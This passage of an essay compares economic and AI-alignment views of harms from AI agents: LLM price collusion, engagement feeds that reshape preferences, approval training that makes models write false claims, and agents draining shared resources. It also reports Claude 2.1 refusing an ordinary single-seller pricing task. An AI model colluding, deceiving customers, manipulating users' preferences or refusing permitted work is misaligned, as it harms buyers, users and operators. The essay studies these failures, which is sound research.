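A merchant might also set a limit in advance, such as a ban on collusion. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks GPT-4 whether it would lead him to collude with other sellers and is told that it won't. If the model's prices then stay high, whether it has broken the limit depends on what "collude" means. Lawyers generally look for an agreement, and there isn't one. Many economists define collusion as high prices kept in place by the threat of retaliation, and by that definition the model may have colluded despite its answer. The merchant could settle this by writing a more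 precise instruction, but he earns more money by leaving it vague.

The case is clearer when agents can communicate through more than their prices. Fish and colleagues report that language models used the extra channels to collude in one such experiment, whose results were published in 2026 by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. If an operator had told an agent to obey competition law, this collusion would be ordinary misalignment. Human managers who colluded in this way would have made the kind of agreement that lawyers look for.

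Economics explains the harm to buyers well. The sellers have market power, meaning that they can keep prices above the competitive level. In the market where Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47, and the agents charged 1.79 on average. A customer who values the product at 1.70 would buy it at the competitive price but not at the agents' price, so a sale is lost even though she would pay far more than the product costs to make. The second bakery's lower price moved money from the first baker to the customers, but this lost sale benefits nobody, so the outcome is a market failure.

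"Coordination failure" would be the wrong name for this case, because the two programs coordinate successfully. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) reports a taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues that lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as separate ways that systems of AI agents fail. The proposal to treat system-level harm as a problem of cooperation instead of alignment also fits this case badly, because more cooperation between the sellers makes their customers worse off. Social alignment describes the conflict better, since it counts the customers' interests as well as the sellers', but competition policy has always counted the customers' interests too.

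### Antitrust law without an agreement

Antitrust law has more trouble with these programs than economics does. It usually targets explicit agreements between competitors, and the programs in the experiments made none. Competition authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought it was very hard for people to achieve. Calvano and colleagues suggest that it may be easier for programs, in which case tolerating it would let more harmful conduct go unpunished.

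*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that collusion by AI differs in kind from human collusion, because programs can process whole price histories in milliseconds, carry out punishments without emotion and change strategy too fast for people to oversee. The experiments don't support such a general claim. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, 25 of the 28 pairings of standard learning programs ended at competitive prices, and the small language models didn't collude at all in markets with five sellers. Where programs do keep prices high, the legal difficulty remains, because there is no email or meeting for a prosecutor to find.

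The laws and cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with software that competitors share. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and also bans coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would limit how RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, uses their confidential data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

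The California law and the two cases depend on conspiracy, coercion, confidential data or the terms of a licence. Two sellers whose separate programs watch each other's public prices may involve none of these, which leaves a gap in the law. Legislators and courts drew these lines without the concept of "misalignment", and they couldn't use it to decide where to draw a new one. A firm's responsibility for its software doesn't depend on the word either. In a May 2026 conference speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He said that a company must understand how its pricing technology works, and one might demand much the same about an employee.

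Software also allows remedies that wouldn't work on people. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the market. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that such a test has to include the whole set-up, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on the information it is given. A regulator could also restrict that information, for example by having firms keep rivals' prices out of the program's input, whereas a manager can't forget a rival's price on command. This wouldn't always work, since an agent that wasn't given its rival's price still learned to charge more when the rival, which was given both prices, kept its own high.

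Standard economic theory predicts some of the models' behaviour poorly. It implies that sellers who care less about the future collude less, and human subjects in laboratory markets have behaved that way. Fish and colleagues told their GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest that any mention of the future may have drawn the model's attention to it. Finding such quirks takes experiments on the models themselves, like those alignment researchers often run. Fish and colleagues call this work AI behavioural science.

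An alignment researcher might recommend that developers train their models not to keep prices high. This training could affect many sellers at once, and it matters more if competitors use the same model. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites work by Cao and Hu showing that a shared AI model can itself produce prices above the competitive level. An economist could recommend the same duty because developers, like the navigation companies, may be able to prevent the harm most cheaply.

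Someone has to specify how the model should set prices. It can't be required to undercut every competitor. A seller with no competitors cannot collude, yet when Fish and colleagues tested models in a market with a single seller, Claude 2.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, refused to continue in two of its three runs. In one refusal it wrote that its advice could "potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

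## Social media feeds and language models that compete for attention

Colluding sellers harm buyers by making them pay more, but it is harder to tell whether a social media feed harms its users, because they pay nothing and open the app by choice, often many times a day. Economists usually take such choices as evidence that a product makes people better off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this inference can fail when people use a platform mainly because everyone else does.

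They ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users what payment they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students carried on as usual, and then what they would need if the researchers were asking the others to switch off too. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at the university to switch off together. The students had a reason to answer honestly. For example, the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it for leaving Instagram, but only to people whose answers suggested they would accept it. The team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these averages:

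| What the students were asked | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The $55 is how much better off the average user is using TikTok than being the only one who doesn't. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off today. A student who has left TikTok is therefore $79 better off if the others have left too (55 + 24). That $79 is the harm that other people's use does to someone who stays away, which makes it a textbook externality. For Instagram, the harm is $53.

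Among users who would prefer the platform not to exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of students wanted a world without a maps app, which has no social side.

A ban would still hurt some people, since 40% of TikTok users wouldn't pay anything to get rid of it. But the average student would pay, so those who gain from a collective exit could compensate the students who lose and have money left over. If that money exceeds the profit TikTok would lose, the current situation is a market failure by the strict definition. These results come only from college students, and their answers aren't fully consistent. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for four weeks without it on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

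The right remedy depends on whether the students are stuck like the fishing crews or like the shopkeepers. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a typical trapped user as being like a shopkeeper, who stays away while few others use the platform and joins once enough do. If enough of her friends left together, none of them would have a reason to go back, so an agreement such as phone-free evenings might be enough. The $39 in the table suggests that the students are more like the fishing crews, because the average user still wanted to stay after hearing that others were being asked to leave. However, the students didn't know how many others would actually leave, so their answers don't show what they would do on an empty platform. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the shopkeepers' remedy, because they founded a company, Nomo, that arranges collective time away from social media.

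A tax is less straightforward here than on Pigou's narrow road, because each user makes the platform better for other users and makes life worse for people who stay away. In this sample, a tax heavy enough to end all use would raise average welfare, and some smaller tax could too. Bursztyn and colleagues emphasize regulating design more than taxing use. Companies ordinarily win customers by improving their products, but a platform can also win them by making it worse to be without the product. For example, TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and notifications can steer users to the posts they would most regret missing.

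The software in this case does what the platforms want. The trap doesn't depend on AI, since an expensive car can create the same pressure among neighbours. Economists identified the harm, measured it and derived remedies from it, and the word "misalignment" would not have helped them do any of this.

### What people click on and what they say they want

The trap concerns whether people use a platform at all. AI has more influence over what they see there, because ranking software chooses the posts. Platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, so they want people to stay and click. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes the worry that this leads platforms to favour engaging but harmful content. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's software ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to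 a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

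The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Yet in Twitter's own randomised experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one.

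Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are shown by what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. The engagement feed satisfies revealed preferences well but, at least for political tweets, satisfies stated preferences badly. Neither is obviously the right measure. Milli and colleagues expected readers of the algorithm's tweets to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers reported more of all four emotions. The researchers also ranked the collected tweets by how much users said they valued them, which produced a feed with less anger and hostility but possibly more of what people already agreed with.

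The audit covered one platform for about two weeks, and ranking software has changed since. A newer field experiment, described by Northwestern University (2026), ran for two months and compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed ranked very frequent posters lower and showed people less toxic content, without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform.

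Like Mark's recommendation model, an engagement feed meets the target its operator set. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* uses such feeds as an example of systems that cause polarisation by succeeding at their task. Economists can represent this too. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model the feedback loop between what an algorithm shows users and what they click on, and use it to explain how ranking by popularity can fuel misinformation and polarisation.

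### When a feed changes what people want

Both measures assume that people have preferences that a platform could serve well or badly. Welfare economics depends on this assumption because it measures harm by comparing what people get with what they want. If a feed changes what they want, the same outcome can harm them by their old preferences and benefit them by their new ones.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with small invented examples. In one, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them, so being shown them the first time scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and from then on he gives the same content +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, its total is

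−100 + 100 + 100 + …

This total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead does best by converting Bob, although he would have objected beforehand. Carroll and colleagues also prove more generally that if one action permanently switches a person from one set of preferences to another, and the long-run average score is higher after the switch, a system that plans far enough ahead will always take that action.

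Carroll and colleagues apply this argument to recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to collect more reward over time. Each click counts as a reward from the person as he is at that moment, including any changes the system has caused. They compared eight rules for judging such systems, including rules that let some other version of the person judge, and found a flaw in each.

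| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays. |
| The person at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if he ends up approving of it. |
| The person at the start | Early views are locked in, even if he would have outgrown them. |
| The person he would have become without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on that path, and may still influence him badly. |
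| The person at each moment, but the AI may not change how his preferences develop | Often the AI can do nothing at all. |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait wins, because later disappointment doesn't count. |
| One version that the designers choose | Somebody has to decide which version is right. |
| Every possible version, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | If the versions disagree strongly, only doing nothing passes. |

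Judging a system by the preferences a person has at the start gives it nothing to gain by changing them, but it can still leave the person worse off. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

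The last rule in the table is the Pareto criterion, applied to the possible versions of one person instead of to different people. Like the usual criterion, it can't rank two outcomes when one version gains and another loses. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example, while keeping the numbers the same, can make the influence look desirable. If the −100 came from a child who hates practising the piano and the +100 from the adult who loves playing it, few people would object. So we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate.

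Economists debated whether markets create the wants they satisfy long before social media feeds existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, so satisfying these wants is weak evidence of a benefit. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn most of their tastes from others, including a taste for literature, so a want isn't worthless just because it came from outside. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles went further than Galbraith and argued that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and personalities as well as distribute goods. He concluded that economists can't coherently evaluate a policy without accounting for how it changes the preferences they use to evaluate it.

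Economists have a more practical answer to internalities, the harms people do to their own future selves. For example, someone opens an app for ten minutes, stays for two hours and is exhausted the next day. A tax or a default time limit could reduce such harms, as cigarette taxes do. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their future screen time, and their use fell substantially. The paper's model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

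This approach gives a user's plans priority over what she does while scrolling, which is reasonable when she still agrees with her plan the next morning. It doesn't help with Bob, because once he believes the theories he no longer wants any limit on them. Economists can say that his preferences changed and that someone profited from the change, but to call it a harm they have to choose between judging it by his old preferences and judging it by his new ones. Alignment researchers face the same choice, and neither group has a method for making it.

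Großmann calls the problem "performative target shift" and lists it as one reason alignment is not well defined. The problem also limits what we can learn by asking whether a system departed from a target fixed beforehand. Fixing the target, the third rule in the table, prevents people from changing the standard afterward, but it can lock in views that a person would have outgrown.

Carroll and colleagues explain how a system's design affects its incentive to change people, which the economists' debate does not. A system that plans further ahead has more ways to influence users and more time to benefit from doing so. One that plans only a single step ahead ignores delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Bowles had no reason to ask how many steps ahead a market plans, but engineers can choose how far ahead a feed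 plans. However, the advice from Carroll and colleagues concerns one system and its users, and their invented examples don't show how much today's feeds have changed anyone's lasting preferences.

### Training language models on an audience's approval

A feed selects from posts that people have written, but a language model can also write the posts, and its owner can train it on those that win attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects a model's honesty. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.

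El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models had three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The training went as follows:

1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article, each with some reasoning beforehand.
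2. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, plays 20 members of an audience, each with a different biography. Each one comments on both messages and picks one.
3. El and Zou keep the message that the majority preferred, together with the reasoning behind it, and train the model to produce more like it.
4. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

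The trained model then competed against the untrained version on the test items. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for three kinds of harm: false or misleading claims, populist rhetoric in the campaign statements, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after | Other harm, before → after |
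|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

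The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, but the article gave the toll as at least 78. El and Zou had told the models to be truthful and to keep to the source.

The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more false posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different Llama training runs. With the simpler training, sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. With text feedback, they rose 5.9% and 14.0%. The abstract's election figures combine results from two different models.

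### Whether deception won the votes

El and Zou's results don't always support their conclusion that models become less aligned as they compete more successfully. With the simpler training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, the largest relative increase in the sales task, but Qwen won only 50.1% of the comparisons. In the social media task, Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

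The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, instead of by a biography. The models' win rates rose by about as much as before or more, but the average changes in harm were different:

| Kind of harm | Average relative change, audience with biographies | Average relative change, audience with demographic profiles |
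|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

So with the second audience, the models became better at winning votes without spreading more election disinformation on average. El and Zou accept that only the results for populism and misleading sales claims are robust, and they leave training that suppresses harmful behaviour to future work. One could test directly whether deception causes the gains by removing the false messages before training and checking whether the model still improved.

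El and Zou checked one result with human readers, who compared sales descriptions from Llama before and after text-feedback training. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), the readers said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy, which closely matches the simulated audience's 55.9%. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness is real, but not that false claims produced it. The readers also weren't spending their own money. El and Zou point out that real customers, unlike the simulated ones, can check facts elsewhere and punish a seller who makes things up.

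Later experiments on related questions had mixed results. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied agents that bid against each other, and found that deception can emerge without explicit permission, but that more lying didn't bring more success. Agents deceived more when the instructions allowed it, yet strong models that answered without a separate reasoning stage then won only 66% of the time, compared with 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after a short run of reinforcement learning, but a model trained towards honesty instead lied less often. Neither experiment repeats El and Zou's, but together they suggest that the effect depends on exactly what the training rewards.

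### Pushier salespeople and trained models

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller similarly argue that competition among human sellers ensures that someone will exploit any weakness in buyers that is profitable to exploit. Sellers who hold back lose customers to those who don't, so they can't stop the practice by setting an example. Akerlof and Shiller describe buyers as having a monkey on their shoulder whose tastes decide what they buy, even when those tastes conflict with what would be good for them. An engagement feed serves these tastes, which can differ from what people say they want in surveys like Milli and colleagues'.

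Economics can also explain why the harm persists in each of El and Zou's tasks. The buyer of the watch case can't check the material before paying, which economists call asymmetric information. False news and false campaign claims create externalities because they also hurt people other than the reader, such as voters who live with the result of an election. El and Zou note that economists often describe this kind of problem as a market failure.

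However, their experiment doesn't test Akerlof and Shiller's mechanism. The two messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so no rival firm could respond or go out of business. A monopolist could train its advertising model in the same way. The experiment shows what can happen when a firm optimises for an audience's approval. El and Zou only infer the "race to the bottom", in which each firm lowers its standards because the others do. Simulated economies can test selection between competing agents.

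Training on approval resembles paying salespeople by commission. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. Employees who are paid for the measurable tasks neglect the others, so paying for sales can produce dishonesty that the employer never asked for. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets broke the bank's rules by opening accounts that customers hadn't requested. El and Zou similarly told their models to be truthful but rewarded them only for winning votes.

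The operator had first instructed the models to be truthful, so when the trained models departed from that instruction, they were misaligned in the ordinary sense. A firm that gave no such instruction and was happy with the extra sales would be in Mark's position, and existing terms would cover the harm to customers.

A trained model still differs from a pushy salesperson. If a firm moves a salesperson from commission to a fixed salary, she may stop exaggerating because it no longer earns her more. El and Zou's models gained nothing from winning on the test items, but they exaggerated anyway because training had changed how they write, and they would continue until someone retrained them or blocked their messages. This is a difference of degree, since people form habits too, and Bowles argued that markets shape character. But a habit in a model can spread much faster, because many firms can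 use copies of the same model at once.

Training may also have effects that no theory of sales commissions would predict. Betley and colleagues, whom El and Zou cite, found in 2025 that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated areas. If training on approval has the same effect, a model that learned to exaggerate about watch cases might also become less honest about medicine. El and Zou tested each model on the task it had trained for, so their results don't show whether this happens. If it does, a regulator who checked only the sales pitches would miss part of the damage, and alignment research would provide the reason to test the model on other subjects.

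Both ways of thinking also support other remedies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act already bans deceptive sales practices, and the ban still applies when a firm has a model write the pitch. Checking is also easier, as with Korinek and Balwit's lending algorithm, because the firm can have the model write a thousand pitches before and after training and count the false ones. The company that provides the model can also refuse some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safety checks rejected the job, but the researchers found no comparable restriction on training for sales or for engagement on social media.

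## Simulated economies of AI agents

Simulated economies come closer to real competition than El and Zou's experiment did, because the agents act for many rounds and bear the consequences. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, agents with a fixed goal share a limited resource. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, lets the goals change, because agents that grow faster pass their principles on to more successors.

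### Four agents and a shared reserve

The energy experiment has four agents, each managing electricity for something like a household with solar panels. Each has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Its own battery leaves it 2.75 kWh short, so the four together would need 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve to cover the gap. An agent can also switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand, and it buys whatever it still lacks from the grid at a high price.

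The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and refills each day by

r · S · (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r sets the speed. It refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty, much like a stock of fish. Draining it also reduces its capacity. The researchers varied r, so that the reserve could replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a day.

Each run used four copies of one model, from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Each agent's prompt contained instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and to limit grid purchases and switched-off demand. It also contained a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others took. Each run lasted 24 rounds, a number hidden from them, and there were ten runs for each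 model in each condition.

The table shows how far below half full the reserve was, on average, over a run. Zero means it never fell below half full, and 100% would mean it was always empty.

| Model | 13.75 kWh a day | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |

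All three models preserved the reserve when it could replenish as much as they needed, and overused it when it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, the agents nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs and then had to buy from the grid. Over 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

The agents could have avoided this. In the scarcest condition, demand exceeded the best possible refill by 1.83 kWh a night. If each agent had used about half a kilowatt-hour less each night, the reserve would have stayed near half full, leaving aside some wear. The researchers' own calculation confirms that a single planner with the same options would have preserved it.

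The earlier *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) found similar failures in GovSim, a simulation it introduced in which language-model agents harvest a renewable resource together. Only the largest models ever kept the resource going, and even the best did so less than 54% of the time. The energy experiment adds a comparison with abundance, which shows that whether the models drain a shared resource depends on the circumstances.

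### What Hardin and Ostrom would have predicted

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined herdsmen who ruin an open pasture by adding cows, for the same reason that the fishing crews overfish their bay. His argument predicts the pattern in the table fairly well. When the reserve refills faster than the agents use it, one agent's use does little harm to the others, and the tragedy doesn't occur.

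But Hardin's herdsmen act in their own interest, and it is less clear that the agents did. The researchers calculated what purely selfish agents would do, depending on how much they valued later rounds. If an outcome's value is multiplied by 0.95 for each round of delay, selfish agents preserve the reserve even in the scarcest condition. If the multiplier is 0.90, they drain it, and the average shortfall is 58.2%, almost the same as Grok's. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The models acted as if later rounds hardly mattered, although their instructions covered the whole run.

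*Draining the Energy Commons* calls this a system-level alignment failure. But the agents also did badly at their own task, since they bought the grid power they were supposed to limit. This looks more like poor planning, as with the pricing programs that missed profitable price cuts. However, an agent may not have been able to save the reserve alone. The paper reports only one stable outcome for each level of patience, so it doesn't show whether patient agents could also get stuck draining the reserve. If they could, this would be a strict coordination failure, like that of the shopkeepers.

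When the researchers set the models to a higher reasoning effort in the scarcest condition, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 45.5% to 10.2%, but the other two models did no better. Economists had already shown that sufficiently impatient users will deplete a shared resource. But without an experiment, neither they nor anyone who called the problem misalignment could have said which language models would behave impatiently.

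The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that the ruin Hardin predicted is not inevitable. Many communities have looked after fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations by agreeing on rules, watching each other and punishing offenders, lightly at first. The energy agents could do none of this, so Ostrom's account also predicts that they would struggle. It predicts which remedies should help, too. In GovSim the agents could talk, and *Cooperate or Collapse* found that communication was key to success.

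Another remedy tried in GovSim was to tell each agent in its prompt how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes. This treats overuse partly as a failure to foresee the consequences, which neither Hardin nor Ostrom emphasised. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lists later studies that tried sanctions, reputations and elected leaders, the institutions that a reader of Ostrom would try first. The energy experiment tested no remedy.

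Hardin also argued that appeals to conscience eventually eliminate conscience, because people who restrain themselves voluntarily leave fewer descendants than people who don't. The energy agents had no descendants, so this couldn't happen to them.

### A farming game in which principles spread

Chassang, an economist at Princeton, built a game in which it could. It has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, each run by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each farm has a "constitution", a list of up to ten short principles in plain English, which is also its only memory. A round goes as follows:

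1. Planting: each farm chooses between two kinds of seed. Good seeds have different yields, and rotten ones produce nothing.
2. Trading: the program pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each learns about the other's principles and accepts or refuses to trade. They can brew beer only if both accept.
3. Sharing: each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
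4. Revision: the model updates the farm's constitution in the light of the last round.
5. Replacement: 40 farms close and 40 new ones open. A farm's chance of winning each new one is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits the winner's constitution.

Chassang also analyses a simpler version with mathematics. A farm that sends a share s of its beer to humans chooses s to maximise

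log(1 − s) + α · log s

where α is the weight it gives to humans compared with its own growth. At the maximum, the gain from sharing a little more equals the loss, so α/s = 1/(1 − s), which gives

s = α/(1 + α)

A farm with an α of 0 shares nothing, one with an α of 1 shares half, and one with an α of 3 shares three quarters.

Suppose that 99 of 100 farms are sharers, with an α of 1, and one is a non-sharer, with an α of 0. They all brew the same amount and trade with anyone. For simplicity, suppose also that every farm is replaced each round, exactly in proportion to investment. The sharers reinvest half of their beer and the non-sharer reinvests all of it, so the ratio of non-sharers to sharers doubles every round, from 1:99 to 2:99, 4:99 and so on.

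| Rounds played | Non-sharers | Share of all beer that humans get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 46.3% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 30.4% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 4.4% |

The non-sharers are a majority after seven rounds, although no farm has switched. In a game with random replacement, the first non-sharer might win no new farms by chance. If a lottery assigned the 100 new farms in the first round, this would happen about 14% of the time. But new non-sharers keep appearing as farms revise their principles, and only one of them has to spread.

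### Refusing to trade with selfish farms

A farm that shares with humans can counter farms that don't by refusing to trade with them, since no farm can brew beer alone. Chassang calls farms that follow this rule altruistic enforcers. But a farm that shares with humans and trades with anyone finds more partners than an enforcer does, so it grows faster. As these tolerant farms become common, non-sharers again have partners.

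A recursive rule closes this gap. A farm with this rule rejects partners that don't share and partners that lack a similar rule, so a tolerant farm now loses its trade with enforcers too. Suppose enforcers share half their beer and selfish farms make up a fraction u of the population. Enforcers can trade only with enforcers, so each invests (1 − u)/2 on average. Selfish farms can trade only with selfish farms, so each invests u on average. The two amounts are equal when u is one third. Selfish farms die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more.

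Both outcomes are stable, so the recursive rule turns a problem like that of the fishing boats into one like that of the shopkeepers. But the selfish outcome is more secure. Sharing collapses if a run of bad luck turns a third of the enforcers selfish, while a selfish population starts sharing only if two thirds of its members become enforcers. Chassang shows that if random changes are rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of ten farms will, over a long time, spend 512 times as long in the selfish state as in the sharing one. Each additional farm doubles this ratio.

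Chassang therefore proposes a "pragmatic" rule. In the mathematical version, pragmatic farms share nothing and trade with everyone while they are in a minority, so they grow as fast as selfish farms. They exclude other farms from trade and share with humans only once they have a large enough majority. With suitable thresholds, the population then spends at least half its time with all farms pragmatic and humans getting their beer.

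The language-model version is milder. Pragmatic farms share 50% with humans if their partner is committed to sharing and 30% if not. They relax their trading rules when the average farm shares less than 40%. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 rounds for each starting constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans (units) | All beer brewed (units) | Trades that both farms accepted |
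|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruism | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcement | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Recursive enforcement led farms to send humans a larger share of less beer, so humans got hardly more than under the simpler boycott. Pragmatic enforcement gave them 83% more than simple altruism did, but the pragmatic farms still shared less and less over time. With the other three constitutions, farms were sending only about 6% of their beer to humans by the last 20 rounds. Chassang found a similar ranking with Qwen3-8B, the small model that El and Zou had also used.

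The farms rarely became openly selfish. Many constitutions still mentioned humans at the end, but their commitments to humans had become weaker or conditional, or notes about seeds had crowded them out.

This makes it unclear how much of the decline comes from competition. In each round, there is a 25% chance for each farm that the program picks one of the farm's ten slots for principles and has the model write a new principle there, using only the last round's results. A sharing rule in one slot therefore has a 2.5% chance per round of being overwritten, and only about 8% of such rules would last 100 rounds even without competition between farms. If farms that lost the rule shared nothing, humans would get about 18% of the beer over the whole run, not far above the 13.9% they got from simple altruists. This is a rough estimate, because the model might write a new sharing rule or weaken an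 old one at other times. But it suggests that careless rewriting could explain much of the altruists' decline.

The starting constitutions differ in length as well as in strategy. An enforcer's rule about its partners also mentions giving 40% to humans, so a farm that loses its own sharing rule still has a reminder to share. A run in which farms rewrite their principles but win new farms at random would show how much competition adds to the effect of rewriting.

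### Whether this is anything new

Chassang describes alignment as a property of a group as well as of a single agent. In the worked example, an inspector who tested every farm at the start would find 99% of them aligned, but would learn little about what humans get ten rounds later without also knowing how fast the exceptions grow. The first non-sharer is misaligned in the ordinary sense if its designers told it to share, but its spread depends on the rules of the whole economy.

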